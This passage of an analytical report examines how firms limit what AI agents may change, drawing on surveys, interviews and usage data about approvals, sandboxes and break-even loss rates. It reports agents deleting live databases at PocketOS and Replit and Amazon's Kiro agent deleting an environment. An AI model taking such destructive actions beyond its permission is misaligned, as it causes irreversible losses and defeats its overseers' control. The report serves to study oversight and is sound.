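Most surveys measure only whether a firm uses AI. They don't distinguish between firms that use AI without agents, firms that use agents but don't let them change live systems, and firms that let agents make changes only after a person approves.

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey.

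Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau has changed the wording of its question about AI use twice in a year. Before November 2025, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". About 12% of companies with at least 250 employees said yes to that version in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to a broader version by February 2026. Some of that increase probably comes from the new wording, so the two figures can't show how fast adoption grew. Under the broader wording, the share rose to 40.7% by October. Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, which may make the next comparison unreliable too.

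Surveys of executives and surveys by business groups give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The British Chambers of Commerce also ran a survey, which IT Brief UK reported in *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, ran one in mid-2025.

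| Survey | Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September to October 2026 | US employers of all sizes | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 staff | At least one AI technology | 20% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, published March 2026 | UK firms, 94% of them small or medium-sized | Actively using AI | 54% |
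| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Actively using AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, June to July 2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |

These figures don't necessarily conflict. Most American employers are very small, and a two-week window misses occasional users. People who care about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with at least ten employees using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. Its survey excludes finance and insurance, as ONS explained in reply to an information request, and an agent's mistakes could be especially expensive in that industry.

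The closest measure of delegation comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to early 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI was most common in sales and marketing and least common in areas such as production and distribution. Most of these firms therefore seem to use AI for work where a person can still catch a mistake. But the Bureau didn't ask what the AI had permission to do, so a firm could truthfully report that AI only helps its engineers even if its agent can delete a database.

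The McKinsey survey is more useful on agents. Of its respondents, 23% said their organisations were expanding their use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting. No more than 10% reported expanding agents in any particular function. Each response is one person's account of a whole organisation, and the figures don't show whether the agents could change anything important.

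### What firms let agents change

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents about how their systems work. They received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in use or in pilot, and also interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Just over half served the company's own employees. Teams often started with employees because mistakes would do less harm and experts were nearby to catch them.

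The data comes from April to November 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, so many firms have probably raised their step limits. The respondents came largely from conferences, online courses and the researchers' own networks. The researchers recommend using the study to understand how teams approach deployment, not to estimate how common each practice is.

The companies in the interviews limit their software operations agents in different ways. At one, an agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the systems itself. At another, the agent recommends fixes and engineers carry them out. A third lets an agent that maintains infrastructure explore without a fixed plan, but only in a sandbox, and the agent's changes have to pass automated tests before they reach production.

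For the firm in the running example, the cost of the first of these lines depends on how often an agent with write access causes a severe loss. Suppose a read-only agent saves $20 per ticket instead of $50, because an engineer still has to make the repair, and that neither the agent nor the engineer ever causes a severe loss. Giving the agent write access would then pay only if its severe-loss rate were below 1 in 16,700. At 1 in 50,000, the firm would give up $20 per ticket, or $200,000 a year, by keeping the agent read-only. But if the firm knew only that the rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, a cautious manager would choose the read-only agent, which saves $20 per ticket whatever the rate, over one that might lose an average of $50 per ticket.

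In health insurance, one team built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up what the policy covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but can't change the sequence. Another model scores how confident it is in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The firm may discover a mistake only much later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval, so it can't rely on quick feedback to correct the agent.

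Agents that deal directly with customers have tighter limits. Teams often restrict which documents these agents can search, fix the order of their actions, and require a person's approval at critical steps. Approval is hard to fit into a phone call because a voice agent has to reply at the speed of conversation, so firms that use voice agents have to rely more on limiting what the agents are permitted to do. But even an agent that can't issue refunds can make promises, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misdescribed a discount. Public accounts rarely include the amount an agent may spend or refund without approval.

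Coding tools increasingly use software to decide which actions an agent can take without human review. Cursor, the tool that PocketOS was using, runs many commands without review because they are on an approved list or can act only inside a sandbox. A classifier decides whether to allow most of the others. When Cursor's engineers tested the classifier repeatedly on the same case, it sometimes allowed the action six times and blocked it four. They took this as a sign that their written policy was too vague. A firm that writes rules for human reviewers could run the same test by showing several reviewers the same request.

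### How much freedom users give agents

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, about 80% of tool calls by customers' agents came from a system that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

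That change makes sense for mistakes that develop slowly, such as an agent spending an hour on the wrong approach. It gives little protection against quick, irreversible actions, such as the PocketOS agent's deletion of the database in nine seconds. Interruptions may also have risen simply because users were approving fewer actions individually. A user who approves every action can stop the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it.

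The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, the value of a typical task, estimated from freelance job postings, rose by about 25%. People were therefore delegating more valuable work, which raises the savings from delegation but may also raise the loss from an accident.

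Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that about 88% of Google's code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Someone may have steered the agent because it couldn't do the job alone, and people may still have reviewed the other 12% of changes before they took effect, so the figure doesn't show how many changes people approved.

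A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to describe faster progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts are compatible if agents do much of the work while people keep directing it.

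### Do lines follow reversibility?

If firms follow the break-even rule, they should decide what an agent can do alone mainly by how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could undo it, and less by the agent's success rate.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues mostly support this. The only agent with complete freedom to explore worked in a sandbox, where mistakes are easy to reverse. Teams whose agents had write access used rule-based checks before changes reached production. Others kept their agents read-only. Success rates alone don't easily explain these choices, since a sandbox doesn't make an agent better at its job.

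But success rates matter too. Several teams added human verification because their agents made more mistakes on complex tasks. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions may have fallen simply because a better agent needs less help, rather than because the firm decided to give it more permissions.

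Step limits fit the prediction poorly. An agent can wipe a database in its first step or spend 50 steps harmlessly reading log files. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited steps because the problem was difficult, planning was unpredictable and agents caused delays. Step limits can prevent errors from building up, but a firm worried about severe losses would do better to restrict particular actions.

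Experience also seems to affect autonomy. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly rather than jumping after each new model release, which suggests that users were gradually gaining trust or attempting bigger tasks, not mainly responding to better models. Reversibility seems to explain what firms let an agent do, while success and experience help explain how long they let it work on its own. Nobody has tested this properly by comparing tasks with the same success rate but different potential losses.

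### Does approval go where losses are largest?

If firms follow the review rule, they should often require approval for dangerous actions and rarely for harmless ones. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 73% of tool calls, but only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, so most human involvement went to actions that appeared reversible. Some of that involvement was meant to improve the work, so not all of it should be counted as wasted safety effort.

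These averages don't show the most important figure, which is how often a person approved the irreversible calls. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about one in 460 of all tool calls would be irreversible and made without human involvement. The true share would be lower if firms supervise dangerous actions more closely.

Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks, at 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler, compared with 87% for the simplest, such as editing a line of code. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because complex tasks often aren't more dangerous. A compiler written in a sandbox may be very hard to build but do little harm if it fails, while a one-line change to a live payment system could be disastrous. Approving every step also becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

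Anthropic also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy, both from 1 to 10:

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking whether systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

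Riskier groups have less autonomy in this table, as predicted, but Anthropic chose the examples for their extreme scores on risk or autonomy, which can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the full data. Across all the groups, few combined high risk with high autonomy, which is better evidence. However, most groups were low-risk anyway, Claude estimated both scores, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The low risk score for cryptocurrency trading also looks odd unless the trades were small or simulated.

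Agents request some approvals on their own initiative. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for approval before an action only 11% of the time. It more often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%) or to collect test results (21%). These stops can improve the work, but they are no substitute for fixed approval rules, because an agent won't stop to ask about a danger it doesn't recognise.

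The insurance team sends low-confidence cases to experts, which can select different cases than the review rule would. Suppose a $10 check would catch every mistake. A case with a 5% chance of a $100 mistake has an expected loss of $5, so it isn't worth checking. A case with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $500,000 mistake has an expected loss of $100, so it is well worth checking, even though the agent is almost certain to get it right. A firm that reviewed only low-confidence cases would check the first and skip the second. Confidence scores work well when mistakes cost about the same, but otherwise the firm also needs to consider the size of the loss.

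Coding tools that use approved lists and sandboxes come closer to the prediction because they require review only for actions the lists and sandboxes don't cover. The evidence suggests that approval is partly concentrated on dangerous actions but still covers a great many harmless ones.

### Do firms tighten after a loss?

Some companies have tightened their rules after an accident. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

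Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after its Kiro coding agent was involved in an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and said someone had set up the access controls wrongly.

These examples show that some firms tighten their controls after an accident, but not how often. Companies have good reason to announce new safeguards after an embarrassing one, but are unlikely to publicise changing nothing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were less careful about approvals than other developers, though this may be because they use agents more.

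In the model, whether a firm should pull back after a loss depends on what it believed about its agent before. Suppose again that the agent is either a good one that causes a severe loss once in 100,000 runs or a bad one that causes one every 5,000. If the firm began with even odds and had at least one severe loss in its first 10,000 runs, it should now be about 90% sure that it has the bad agent, so it should stop. If it had begun 99% sure that the agent was good, it should still be about 92% sure after the same result. Its estimated loss rate would be about 1 in 38,500, well below break-even, so carrying on would be reasonable.

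Even a confident firm should fix a specific weakness that an accident reveals. Replit and Amazon did this by changing access to live systems, which probably makes more sense than reducing the use of agents everywhere. No public data tracks the same firms' permissions over time, so it is unknown whether firms relax such rules after a few months without an accident.

### Other reasons for caution

Firms might restrict agents for reasons that have little to do with severe losses, the simplest being weak returns. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* reports that the average number of AI tools per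 adopting UK firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years.

Weak returns and fear of severe losses are hard to separate, because a smaller saving lowers the break-even rate of severe losses. If each ticket in the running example saved only $5, the firm could accept at most one severe loss in 100,000 runs. The agent causes one in 50,000, so it would lose the firm an average of $5 per run. A manager could truthfully say either that the agent was too risky or that it saved too little. Firms that have deployed agents report better returns. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of those who had compared an agent with other software or human work preferred the agent, though firms whose agents failed would mostly be missing from that sample.

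Five of the 20 teams interviewed said that connecting agents to older systems, with their existing security and compliance rules, had limited what the agents could do or where they could be used. An agent might be read-only, for example, only because nobody has built a safe way for it to write to the old system. That limit could disappear quickly once the firm replaces the system, even if the agent is no safer.

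Regulation seems to be a smaller obstacle to using agents than technical performance. In a survey of people who build agents, 17% ranked compliance as their top challenge, while 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability. Finance and banking was one of the most common areas for deployed agents, despite being heavily regulated. But engineers may notice technical problems more than legal ones, and a project that lawyers stopped early would not have entered the survey. Regulation could also determine where a firm requires approval without preventing it from using an agent.

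Blame is harder to measure. A security chief who approves an agent may get little credit for the time it saves and most of the blame for an accident. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, warns that a company's first serious agent incident will set back its AI programme. Someone worried about blame might require human approval for every action, even if reviewers catch little, because the approval shows that a person was responsible. That would help explain why so much human involvement goes to harmless actions, but requiring approval for everything is also the easiest rule to write, and tools often make it the default. A lack of insurance cover may also make firms cautious, although no survey here separates its effect from that of the other reasons.

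### When firms delegate too much

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas very few Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's is based on how long a person would take. A 50% success rate also doesn't measure the risk of severe losses, so a firm could sensibly give its agent less autonomy than it could handle. Anthropic also sells agents, which gives it a reason to favour this interpretation.

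Other evidence suggests that some people already delegate too much. A user who has completed 750 sessions without a severe loss can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 250 per session. If each session saves $50, that record is enough to justify full autonomy when the worst likely loss is below $12,500. This may be enough for a developer whose code is backed up elsewhere, but it is far from enough for someone with access to a $500,000 database. The user could also rely on other people's experience with the same tool, but those people may have given it far fewer permissions.

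Many firms know little about how their agents perform. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they interviewed had no formal set of test tasks. Teams said they prioritized quality and correctness over security, even though 69% of deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. A read-only agent can still leak such data, so a firm that treats every read-only agent as safe may have drawn the line in the wrong place.

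Employees can also bypass their firm's limits. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports from Census Bureau data that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some workers were using AI that their firm had not formally adopted. Most of that use was probably harmless writing and searching, but Anthropic warns in its guide that employees also connect agents to company systems without telling anyone. Anthropic argues that refusing every request encourages this and leaves the firm with no records and usually no way to switch the agents off.

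Ordinary surveys would miss much of this. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed the person responsible for technology at 3,500 businesses by phone in early 2025, and it acknowledges that it can't measure unapproved use. A firm can have a strict policy but careless practice, and its managers may see only the policy. The firm could find out more by listing every access token that can delete data or move money and checking which agents can reach each one. The PocketOS case showed that this search needs to cover more than the agents' official settings.
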